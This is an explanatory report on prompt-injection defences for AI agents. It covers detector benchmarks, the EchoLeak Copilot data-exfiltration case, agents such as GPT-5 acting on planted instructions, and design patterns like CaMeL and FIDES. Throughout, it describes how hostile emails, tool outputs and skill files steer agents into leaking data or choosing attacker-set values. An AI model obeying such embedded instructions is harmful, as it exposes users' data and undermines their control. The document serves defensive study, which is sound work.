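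Better visibility may not reveal what a customer is doing, either. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that every method of adversarial distillation it describes also has benign uses. For instance, researchers often have a strong model grade other models' answers. A rival can request the same grades with full explanations and train a model on the explanations.

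Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompt-injection competition HackAPrompt, extends the argument about placement to jailbreaks. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that only the laboratory that builds a model can prevent it from producing harmful information, because a user refused by a company's chatbot can put the same request to the underlying model elsewhere. This is a fair point about harm to the world, but it leaves out the company's reputation. A filter would have been of some use to the recruitment startup whose automated account threatened people on Twitter, even if the same text was available elsewhere.

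Palit and Woods also ask whether companies need outside tools, since makers ought to build secure models in the first place. They conclude that companies do, partly because some fine-tune a model (train it further on their own material) or develop their own, and so can't leave all the security work to an outside provider.

The provider's position is less of an advantage against indirect injection. The provider receives the employee's question, the retrieved emails and the proposed tool call, but usually not the company's records of who may send what to whom.

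### Buyers can't measure quality

Schulhoff describes how he thinks companies come to buy guardrails, though he admits the account is somewhat speculative. A head of security hears that prompt injection is a serious problem and calls a vendor. The vendor runs an automated attack tool against the company's models and finds plenty of failures, which always happens because no current model resists every attack. The vendor then sells the company a guardrail that it claims will catch almost all such attacks.

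A maker's claim that its guardrail works usually rests on tests with a fixed set of prompts. Schulhoff objects that people wrote those prompts to attack other models, so the results are weak evidence of how the guardrail would handle someone trying to get past it. He and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested guardrails and other defences against adaptive attackers, and found the defences far easier to defeat than their makers had reported. He expects a market correction once companies notice this.

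If he is right about how buyers choose, their choices could also explain which gaps exist. A vendor can show a typed attack and the resulting alarm in a minute. To show that a product links three suspicious sessions spread over a week, the vendor would need a week and the customer's logs. Buyers who can't tell whether this linking works won't pay extra for it, so a vendor has little reason to build it well.

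The public figures for Lakera Guard show how hard the comparison is. Its recall ranged from 50% to 95% across the tests by Palit and Woods and by Li and colleagues. Techzine, reporting on Check Point's purchase of Lakera, relayed a detection rate above 98% and a false positive rate below 0.5%. These figures may all be accurate for the prompts tested, but the company with the email assistant can't tell from them how many hostile emails Lakera Guard would miss.

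NSS Labs' *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* says that terminology is inconsistent and that demonstrations often show only narrow successes. *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, from the security vendor F5, makes the same criticism in such similar words that the two probably shouldn't count as independent sources. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* adds that a general benchmark can't show whether a guardrail protects a buyer's own models, tools and permissions.

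Most of these critics would profit if buyers believed them. Mindgard and NSS Labs are in the testing business, and Schulhoff sells courses and attack exercises. The academics Palit and Woods are more credible on this point. Only four of the nine proprietary vendors they surveyed offered free trials, and many published very little documentation.

The remedy here is independent testing under conditions like the buyer's own, with attackers who adapt. Palit and Woods suggest working with an organisation such as MITRE, an American non-profit that already evaluates other security products and might persuade reluctant vendors to take part. Better tests wouldn't create much demand for extraction detectors, though, because the model's provider suffers most of the loss from extraction. Even a perfectly informed buyer might sensibly decline to pay for a detector.

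### How far the explanations fit together

Schulhoff holds several of these views at once. He criticises the market, assigns the problem of jailbreaks to the laboratories, and advises companies to restrict permissions and isolate any code that an agent runs. His example of a real danger is an assistant that reads a hostile email and forwards the user's messages to an attacker. Willison worries about the same case.

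Vendors have moved towards the NCSC's position as well. Watts told his audience that language models seem vulnerable by design and that complete protection doesn't look possible. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) warns that relying on static filters creates a false sense of security, and cites both Willison and the NCSC. The company recommends removing unnecessary permissions and adding human oversight, then presents its own platform as the way to secure AI throughout its life. So a customer can accept the NCSC's argument and still buy a guardrail product, one that also checks permissions.

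David C's advice to monitor tool calls leaves room for the kind of product that Vissers sells. Detection and limits each partly compensate for the other's gaps. A restriction on outgoing mail limits the damage from an attack that the detector missed, while a detector may catch a hostile instruction that misleads the employee without sending anything.

The disagreement matters in practice when a company decides how much freedom to give its agent. Someone who trusts the next generation of detectors might let the email assistant write to anyone and screen each message. Willison would not allow that combination of capabilities. Evidence that attackers can defeat text filters doesn't settle the disagreement. Vissers and Schulhoff both cite the study with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Vissers concludes that vendors should monitor what agents do, while Schulhoff concludes that guardrails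 don't work.

### Questions that would separate them

Five questions would do more to decide between the explanations.

1. **Can text alone reveal an embedded instruction?** A useful test would mix hostile emails with ordinary business mail that makes similar requests, and let the attackers adapt. If a detector that saw only the emails caught nearly all the attacks with few false alarms, detection could carry more of the defence than the NCSC thinks. If it failed, but did well once it also received the user's request and the proposed tool call, that would support the vendors who say detectors need more context. Failure even with the full context would be strong evidence for limiting the application first.

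2. **What does limiting an application cost?** Employees could do the same work with a restricted assistant and an unrestricted one. If the restricted version completed nearly as many tasks in about the same time, a company would have little reason to accept the risk of the other. The case for limits would weaken if important tasks failed, or if employees got so many requests for confirmation that they approved them without reading. Detectors would then have to do more of the work.

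3. **Can a detector read purpose from a sequence?** The person who asks who approves payments, then for the finance director's emails, then for a note in the same tone may be a thief or the director's new assistant. Vendors of behavioural monitoring would gain support if their products caught such attacks without repeatedly flagging staff who had changed jobs or projects. If experienced reviewers with the complete record couldn't separate the two cases, more data of the same kind probably wouldn't help. And if the company's own records were enough, this gap would not be a reason to move detection to the provider.

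4. **Can anyone tell copying from heavy use?** Anthropic says the pattern becomes clear at scale, but its account gives no false positive rate, and the Frontier Model Forum calls detection a significant technical challenge. The providers' argument would be stronger if their checks found copying and left honest heavy users alone, while a product that saw only one customer's traffic could not. If providers also confused the two, moving the detector wouldn't close the gap. A gateway product that reliably recognised copying from a single customer's traffic would show that the provider's wider view wasn't essential.

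5. **Can buyers compare products?** The critics would be right about the present market if careful buyers still couldn't predict from published scores which product would work best in their own applications. Whether this causes the gaps is harder to establish. The best evidence would be what vendors do after credible comparisons appear. If they soon improved at screening retrieved content and long conversations, poor information had probably been holding them back. If buyers could see the differences and would pay for better coverage, but every product went on missing the same attacks, the cause would more likely be the technology or the place where the product sits.

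## Why instructions hidden in retrieved content are hard to detect

"Forward this to finance" in an email may be an attack or an ordinary request. If an employee has told her email assistant to carry out her manager's requests, and her manager writes those words above an invoice, the assistant should forward the invoice. If a stranger writes them and she has asked only for a summary, the assistant should forward nothing. A detector that receives only those words has to give them the same score in both cases. Adding the sender's name helps only if the detector also has a record of what that sender may ask for.

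### The text doesn't show who may decide

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) says that a web page's author is entitled to decide what the page contains, but not to change the user's task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to define indirect injection as content meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not it is worded as an instruction.

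In one example, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer claims that $1,074.99 is due. This claim is an injection, even if it contains no command, because the buyer may describe the damage but may not set the refund. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false reason would be an ordinary lie, because the buyer is the right source for that answer.

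Most earlier tests planted commands that diverted the agent to a different task. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, instead tested attacks that corrupt the task the user asked for. They built 90 cases in which an agent helps inside a company, maintains a software project or settles marketplace disputes, and wrote 1,343 attacks for them. Some attacks openly stated the result the attacker wanted, while others misstated a rule, a fact or the meaning of a figure to bring about the same result. An attack succeeded if the harmful result defined for that case appeared in the agent's actions or output.

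A defence that detects and removes injected text held openly stated attacks to a 2.4% success rate. Attacks that misrepresented the meaning of a figure succeeded 9.5% of the time, and those that made a false claim about the current facts succeeded 12.1%. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues rewrote the attacks to make them harder to detect. These rates are modest, but a company that tested its detector only with openly stated commands would have expected a rate near 2%.

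Even people who can see the whole case can disagree about which source has authority. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases and agreed 98.2% of the time on whether the attack would cause the defined harm, but only 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request settled the disputed decision and ruled out the attacker's result. Some of those drafts were probably just unclear, and the researchers revised or dropped the ones that failed review. The finished cases are easier in this respect than ordinary requests at work, since every request names the record to rely on for the decision. An employee who asks what a supplier wants done about an invoice doesn't usually specify which source to trust for bank details.

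Meta's experience with its open detector, Prompt Guard, suggests how hard it is to learn to detect injections from text. The first version had separate labels for jailbreaks and injections. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* advised developers to apply only the jailbreak label to user input and both labels to third-party content, where Meta expected no "prompt-like" text. Business email doesn't fit that expectation, because people write it largely to make requests.

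Meta dropped the injection label from the second version of its Prompt Guard detector. The label was meant to catch text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, an objective that Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* calls "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, so the detector isn't designed to catch an instruction like "forward this to finance" from a stranger.

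A detector could instead receive the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but it would also have to use them well. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* describes a test of two general-purpose judge models on 13,054 tool calls, each shown with the conversation and the list of available tools. The judges had to decide whether each call was right for the request. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.09 and 0.38. Giving the weaker judge, FlowJudge, three worked examples raised its score to 0.5, but repeated runs on the same material often gave different verdicts. The bad calls were ordinary mistakes, and neither judge had been trained for this job, so the result is weak evidence about purpose-built products. But like LLM Guard's results, it suggests that more context alone isn't enough.

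### Long documents and unfamiliar formats

Retrieved material is also longer than a typed question. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 2,000 characters, less than a page. Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel.

Splitting lets the detector cover the whole document, but it gives a harmless document more chances to trigger a false alarm. A 10,000-token contract makes 20 segments. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless segments, each independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5%. The real figure would probably be lower because segments of one contract resemble each other. Splitting can also cut an instruction in half or separate it from the sentence that explains why it is there.

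Detection also depends heavily on the format of the content. Mozilla.ai ran ten open-source detectors on attacks from BIPIA, a public benchmark that hides instructions in realistic emails, tables and other material. The test used 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables containing attacks, plus 11,248 harmless prompts from another collection. The results for five of the detectors are below. The last column isn't in Mozilla.ai's post but was calculated from the precision and recall it reports for emails.

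| Detector | Recall, emails | Recall, tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 25% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |

Sentinel looked like a good choice for emails but was nearly useless on tables, so a company that chose it after testing it on emails would have had almost no protection for attached spreadsheets.

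PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts in Mozilla.ai's test, so Mozilla.ai was generous to conclude that it performed admirably and was permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. The harmless examples were chat prompts, while the attacks were in emails and tables, so a detector could have separated the two groups partly by format. Because all the harmless examples were chat prompts, the test also couldn't measure how often PIGuard would flag a normal invoice.

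Some products never receive the content that contains the hidden instructions, so even a perfect detector would miss them. A guardrail attached to a model on AWS, for example, doesn't cover the data that an agent's tools fetch. Complete coverage is even harder for programming agents. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracks 12 kinds of input through which such an agent can read hostile text, including error messages, logs and the output of its own commands. A developer may send every document to the detector but not think to send error messages.

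### Ten attacks in a million documents

Suppose an assistant retrieves one million documents, and ten of them contain hidden instructions. A detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, which would be a good result in most published tests. It catches nine of the ten attacks but also wrongly flags about 5,000 other documents, so only about one alarm in 557 is real.

Precision depends on recall $r$, the false positive rate $f$ and the share of documents that are malicious, $p$:

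$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

When attacks are this rare, precision is roughly $rp/f$, where $r$ is recall, $p$ is the share of documents that contain an attack, and $f$ is the false positive rate. Halving the false positive rate would roughly double precision, while raising recall from 90% to 100% would hardly change it. For half the alarms to be real at 90% recall, the detector could wrongly flag only nine in a million harmless documents, a false positive rate of 0.0009%.

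The effect of the false alarms depends on how the company handles them. Reviewing 5,000 alarms at two minutes each would take an analyst about 167 hours, and the tenth attack would still get through. Automatic blocking avoids that work but removes information from the assistant's answers. If the assistant retrieves ten harmless emails for each question, about 5% of questions ($1 - 0.995^{10}$) would lose at least one of them, possibly the supplier's email.

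Published false positive rates are often higher than the one in this example. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an account of Meta's own tests, reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of the attacks in a private dataset when Meta tuned it to a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, the million documents would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Ahmed and colleagues reduced attack success from 71.4% to 11.3% on 5,080 samples by combining checks on the user's input, limits on the authority of retrieved text and an audit of the answer. Their false positive rate was 4.8%, or 48,000 false alarms per million harmless inputs.

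Vocabulary is a common cause of false alarms. NotInject, a test set published in 2024, contains 339 harmless texts with words that often occur in injections, such as "ignore". Leading detectors of the time classified only about 60% of them correctly, not far above guessing. InjecGuard, a detector from the same researchers, was trained to rely less on such words and so avoid false alarms. PIGuard, its renamed successor according to Mozilla.ai's page on *InjecGuard*, still flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts in Mozilla.ai's test.

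A company can improve these odds by checking fewer documents, for example by running the detector only when the assistant has read mail from outside and is about to send something. If that reduced the million documents to 10,000 without losing any of the ten attacks, the same detector would catch nine and raise about 50 false alarms, which one person could review in an afternoon. But the product would need information about where each document came from and what the assistant was about to do.

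### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. They named it EchoLeak. An attacker outside the company could send an employee one email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email and send internal data to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The flaw put at risk any data Copilot could retrieve for the employee, including other messages and company documents.

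Microsoft had a classifier to catch injections in retrieved content, but the researchers' email got past it because the email read like a message to a person. The controls that should have stopped data from leaving through links and images also failed, so the missed detection led to a leak. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said it knew of no affected customers.

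EchoLeak is a clear example of an email that was harmless for the employee to read but dangerous for her assistant to process. It doesn't show how often such classifiers fail, because it is a single case and the researchers were looking for a way past them.

### Filters in working agents

Researchers have to test a detector on an agent doing real tasks to measure how much it helps, because a missed injection does no harm if the agent doesn't follow it. The standard test of this kind is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024 with 629 combinations of task and attack. The agent uses tools in simulated settings such as an office or a bank, and the attacker's text appears in the tools' output. The benchmark checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

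In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) ran several filters (detectors that delete the retrieved content they flag) on 180 of those combinations. He works at Microsoft Azure, and the last row of the table is his own defence, which isn't a filter. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the number of harmless tasks the agent completed as a percentage of the number it completed with no defence.

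| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48.3% / 100% | 48.9% / 100% | 18.3% / 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 20.5% / 100% | 22.8% / 100% | 11.7% / 100% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% / 58.2% | 0.6% / 62.7% | 0% / 57.8% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% / 90.6% | 7.2% / 94.1% | 5.6% / 102.2% |

PIGuard stopped nearly every attack, but it also kept the agents from completing about 40% of their harmless work. Mozilla.ai's figures are similar, although the two tests used different material. Few companies would keep an assistant that failed so often when it wasn't under attack.

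Prompt Guard 2 didn't reduce the agent's performance on harmless tasks, but it missed many attacks. When it did catch one, it often deleted information the user needed, because the hostile instruction was in the same message. On gpt-oss-20b, the agent completed 55% of the users' tasks under attack with no defence and 31% with Prompt Guard 2. An attacker who couldn't take over the assistant could therefore still cause the filter to delete the supplier's email.

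The same detector did much better in Meta's own AgentDojo test, where 3.3% of attacks succeeded. The agents, attacks and detector settings may have differed between the two tests, so neither figure measures how well Prompt Guard 2 works in general.

Another weakness of AgentDojo as a test of detectors is that an agent can do well on it by distrusting every instruction it retrieves, which wouldn't work for an employee whose manager sends requests by email. A successor, AgentDyn, includes tasks in which the agent has to follow helpful instructions from third parties. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports that AgentDyn revealed defences that looked effective on fixed benchmarks but also blocked those helpful instructions. Another successor, AutoDojo, rewrites each attack in response to the defended agent's behaviour. Prompt Guard 2 gave little protection against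 these attacks in Russinovich's tests.

### General safety classifiers on INFUSE

A company that already uses a classifier to screen chats for harmful content may hope to use it on retrieved text too. The INFUSE benchmark includes a test of this. Its agents work on 40 command-line tasks, such as fixing bugs and setting up software. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack in the material the agents read, including attempts to steal passwords, change permissions and install hostile software. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions.

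Across 19 models with no added defence, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. No model refused outright in more than 1% of runs. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as legitimate steps in its job. In the attacked runs, it was compromised 26.3% of the time and completed the user's task 94.3% of the time, so the user would often have had no reason to suspect anything.

For the classifier test, Nguyen and colleagues chose 20 attacks and the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable. They placed Llama Guard or Qwen Guard, two widely used chat-safety classifiers, between the agent and its environment. The classifier checked each piece of incoming text, and the system replaced anything flagged as malicious with a notice. Without a defence, 58.2% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 44.0% with one classifier and 43.8% with the other, so each stopped only about a quarter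 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Telling the agent to follow only its original task, and repeating this after every piece of text it read, reduced attack success to 14.3%. The comparison is uneven because four of the five models received those instructions on only seven of the ten tasks, but the gap is still large enough to make a drop-in classifier look like poor value.

The test doesn't show how well detectors built for injection work, because it used Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, which were trained mainly to recognise harmful requests and answers. A line that asks an agent to change a setting contains no hate speech or threats. The success rates depend heavily on the software around the model. Of the attacks that had already worked, only 22.4% succeeded again when the researchers repeated them in the commercial programming agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The judge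 model may have undercounted successful attacks, because in a sample checked by people it missed 24 of the 60 runs they considered compromised.

### Signals inside the model

Detection is more promising if the detector can use the model's internal activity as well as the text. An instruction the model is about to follow might produce different activity from one it will ignore. This activity would also give the detector some of the context it needs, because the model has already processed the user's request along with the retrieved content.

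Gupta and Tembey, of the security vendor Operant AI, compared five methods of this kind on two open models. Each method scored 2,000 prompts with injections and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

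No method was best on both models. PIShield, which examines the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, scored 0.935 on Google's Gemma but 0.793 on Alibaba's Qwen. A probe trained to recognise that an agent had encountered an injection scored highest on Qwen, at 0.836, but only 0.683 on Gemma.

The more useful result is that detectors performed differently on attacks that worked and attacks that failed. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the trusted instruction, scored 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma for successful attacks, but only 0.691 and 0.636 for failed ones. PIShield, by contrast, detected failed attacks better than successful ones. A company mainly needs to catch attacks that would work, so the detector with the best overall score may be the wrong one to buy.

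But an AUROC of 0.949 summarises performance over all thresholds, so a detector with that score could still wrongly flag far more than nine documents in a million. Gupta and Tembey also cite studies in which such methods had partly learned shortcuts, such as the length of a prompt or the dataset it came from. Companies that rent their models usually can't use these methods.

CounterSteer uses the model's internal activity without detecting anything. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, $h$. Russinovich collected pairs of cases that differed in whether the model followed an embedded instruction, and calculated the average difference between their internal representations. The result is a direction, $\hat{d}$, associated with treating text as an instruction to follow. When the model later processes the result of a tool call, the defence replaces $h$ for every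 token with

$$h - \alpha\sigma\hat{d}$$

and rescales it to its original length. Here $\sigma$ measures how much ordinary values vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The words stay the same, but the model becomes less inclined to obey them. The change applies to all tool results, so there is no alarm threshold for an attacker to stay below.

As the table above shows, the defence stopped most of the AgentDojo attacks and reduced performance much less than PIGuard did. But on gpt-oss-20b, scores for following detailed instructions fell by 15.2 percentage points when the model had to reason about text the defence had altered.

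In 36 of the study's 180 cases, the user had told the agent to act on instructions in the retrieved document. Every attack that still succeeded in the main test on gpt-oss-20b came from that group. Russinovich separated out these cases only after seeing the results, but he used a fixed rule based only on the user's request. When the user has told the agent to follow a document's instructions, the model has good reason to obey them, and suppressing its tendency to obey would also break the user's task.

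The other attacks that were hard to detect put a false value into a legitimate action. Russinovich used a probe on the model's activity over the injected text to predict whether it would adopt the attacker's value, and got an AUROC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. The same kind of probe reached between 0.824 and 0.903 when applied while the model was writing the value. For these attacks, scanning a document more thoroughly as it arrives may not help, and checking the finished tool call has a better chance of catching them.

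### What would show that detection is enough

A convincing test would need many more harmless documents than any of these studies used. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ harmless documents, we can be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below about $3/n$. The 1,000 harmless prompts in Gupta and Tembey's study could at best establish a rate below 0.3%. To show that a detector raises no more than nine false alarms per million harmless documents, researchers would need to test it on about 330,000 of them without a single false alarm. The test documents should be real emails, invoices and logs, not chat prompts.

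The attacks would have to come from adaptive attackers and include false claims as well as commands. A company could reasonably rely on detection for that kind of content if the detector still caught nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have worked and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

The required false positive rate also depends on what an alarm does. If it only asks the employee to confirm an outgoing message, a rate of 0.5% might be acceptable, as long as she reads the request before approving it. If it deletes an email without telling her, 0.5% is probably too high.

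## Designing applications so that a missed injection does little harm

A developer who expects some hostile emails to get past any detector can still limit what the application does after the model reads one. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and nine co-authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, states that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The NCSC also recommends this kind of safeguard.

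### Separating the planner from the reader

In April 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which builds an assistant from two models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given the emails. A second model with no tools, the reader, processes them. When a task requires information from an email, ordinary program code passes the email to the reader and stores the reply under a name such as "email-summary-1". The planner can then have the program display "email-summary-1" to the employee without receiving the text itself.

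Suppose the employee asks only what the supplier wants done about the overdue invoice. The planner lists three steps: find the relevant emails, have the reader summarise them and show her the summary. An instruction hidden in one of the emails may mislead the reader, but it can't add a step that sends a file.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits Debenedetti and colleagues with finding a flaw in the pattern. If a user asks the assistant to send a document to an address in some meeting notes, the reader must extract that address. Anyone who can write in the notes can make the reader return a different address. The planner's steps stay the same, but the document goes to the attacker.

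### CaMeL, line by line

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the two models and adds an interpreter that records where every value came from. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the supplier the document he requested in his last email. The planner sees only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

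```
email   = find_last_email(sender="supplier")
name    = ask_reader("Which document does he want?", email)
address = ask_reader("Where should it go?", email)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The interpreter runs the program one line at a time. It labels the email as text from an outside sender and gives the same label to anything derived from it, including the document's name and the address.

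Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send the company's profit forecast to an outside address. The reader can't send anything itself, but it may follow the instruction as far as returning the forecast's name and the attacker's address.

Before running the last line, the interpreter checks the company's email policy, which allows messages only to trusted recipients. This address came from an outside email and isn't one the company already trusts, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee to approve it. The attack fails even though nothing has identified the email as hostile.

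Labels can also record who may read a piece of data. If the attacker were the supplier, writing from a trusted address, the check on the recipient would pass. A policy on the file could still stop the message, because the supplier isn't allowed to see the forecast.

Willison points out that this design can improve privacy. Reading an email is easier than planning, so the reader can be a small model on the employee's own computer. The planner's provider would then never receive her mail.

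### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before any tool runs. FIDES, developed at Microsoft, instead lets the planner choose each step after the previous one has finished (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). It uses information-flow control, an older computer security technique that labels data and restricts where data with a given label may go.

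FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, the result $z$ is untrusted if either of them was, and only people who could read both may read it:

$$S(z) = S(x) \cap S(y)$$

Here $S(d)$ is the set of permitted readers of data $d$. The agent may send $d$ to a set of recipients $R$ only if $R \subseteq S(d)$, that is, if every recipient may read it. Suppose only the employee, her manager and the finance director may read the forecast, and only the employee and the supplier may read the supplier's email. Then only the employee may read a summary of both, so the agent can't send it to the supplier.

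A second policy lets the agent take actions with consequences, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted text has influenced the decision. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planner by default. The planner can still read it, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks most of its tools.

This would rule out many useful requests, so FIDES also lets the reader answer in a restricted form. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry if it finds one. The reader answers yes or no, and the planner acts on that answer. A hostile email can still cause a wrong answer, but a single yes or no can't carry a new instruction.

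### What still gets through

These designs do little to protect the content of an answer. Costa and colleagues note that an email could tell the reader to produce an empty summary. An email could also make the reader report false bank details, which the employee might then use to pay the supplier. A stricter policy could require the text of every outgoing message to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of outside mail.

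The attacker may also be able to influence which permitted action the assistant takes. If the employee tells the assistant to open a dispute if the supplier admits an error and otherwise schedule the payment, a false statement in the email decides which happens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacker can't add actions to the plan, but can deceive the model that reads the screen and so lead the agent down the wrong branch.

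Label tracking can have gaps too. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that secret information could leave CaMeL without its label, because the tracking doesn't cover every path through a program or the ordinary code around the interpreter. They built a replacement with machine-checked proofs that labels follow the data. An agent running on it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

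Even a correct interpreter depends on correct labels, and some good test results relied on labels chosen with knowledge of the attacks. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. There were 152 successful injections against the unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policies. But the researchers had marked a field as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to work out which fields an outsider can write to, and an attack in a field it overlooked would get through as trusted data.

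### Rules that need less rebuilding

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) is simple enough for a company to apply before it writes any code. An agent may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change something or send data out. The third is broader than the external communication in Willison's trifecta because it includes deleting a file or changing a record. Red Hat describes the same limit in a version by Tim Kellogg, who gives each category a colour and lets no tool or agent have all three.

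The email assistant has all three. Its owner could split it into one agent that reads all mail but can't act, and another that sends messages but sees only what the employee types. She would lose the convenience of doing both in a single request. Red Hat also warns that the rule works only if the company labels everything correctly, and that attackers tend to manipulate sources that people once trusted.

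*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call without changing the agent. Before the first call, the model drafts a list of the websites, files and commands that the user's task requires. It has read nothing from outside at this point, so an attacker can't influence the list. The user confirms or edits it. Ordinary code then allows calls that match the list, blocks forbidden ones and refers unclear ones to the user. Company-wide prohibitions, for example on reading stored passwords, override the list. If the employee asked only for a summary, the list would let the assistant search her mailbox but not send anything.

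Zhao and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models already resisted at least 92.8% of ordinary indirect injection attacks without help, which left little room for improvement. The more informative test used skill files, reusable instructions that teach an agent a procedure. There, the average share of attacks that failed across the models rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. This is a large improvement, though the attacks came from published benchmarks and not from people adapting to ClawGuard.

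The failures that Zhao and colleagues analysed look much like those that separation does not prevent. In one, a skill file contained a hostile instruction disguised as company policy, and the agent gave certain websites a high score without reviewing them. The rules did not block the attack because the agent made no forbidden call.

### The cost in tasks, tokens and time

On AgentDojo's office tasks, GPT-4o completed 75% with no protection and 59% with FIDES and its policies. Completion fell further on banking tasks, from 98.8% to 52.5%. The policies were meant to block many of the tasks that failed, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A better planner improved results on travel tasks, where FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

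Later tests suggest that CaMeL completes fewer harmless tasks than earlier results indicated. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to AgentDojo, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw, the competing system in that comparison, completed 59. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, but Garby and colleagues also found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

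Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object that the usual comparisons credit the unprotected agent with every task it finishes, although a real product would often have stopped to ask for approval. They therefore count the tasks each agent completes without needing approval, and the total number of approvals it needs for the tasks it completes. The results below are for GPT-5 on AgentDojo. PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES, gives the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them.

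| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Same agent with labels and policies | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

By this measure the rules give the agent more freedom, because it can act alone when the labels permit and so interrupts the user less than an agent that has to ask every time. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for an email once. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email instead of each of the ten actions.

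Kolluri and colleagues didn't test with real users, however. They assumed people would approve every harmless action and stop every attack. But people who get too many requests may stop reading them and approve an attack. This mistake does more harm when they vouch for a whole email, because the planner then treats everything in it as trusted.

The extra steps make tasks slower and more expensive. On office tasks with GPT-4o, an agent that only checked labels and policies cost about 1.0 cent per task, compared with 1.7 cents for FIDES and 3.9 for PRUDENTIA. The average number of turns rose from 3.0 for the first agent to 4.1 for FIDES and 5.7 for PRUDENTIA. Kolluri and colleagues didn't record the delay in seconds, but they say it follows the number of turns closely. They hadn't yet tried to reduce the expense or the delay.

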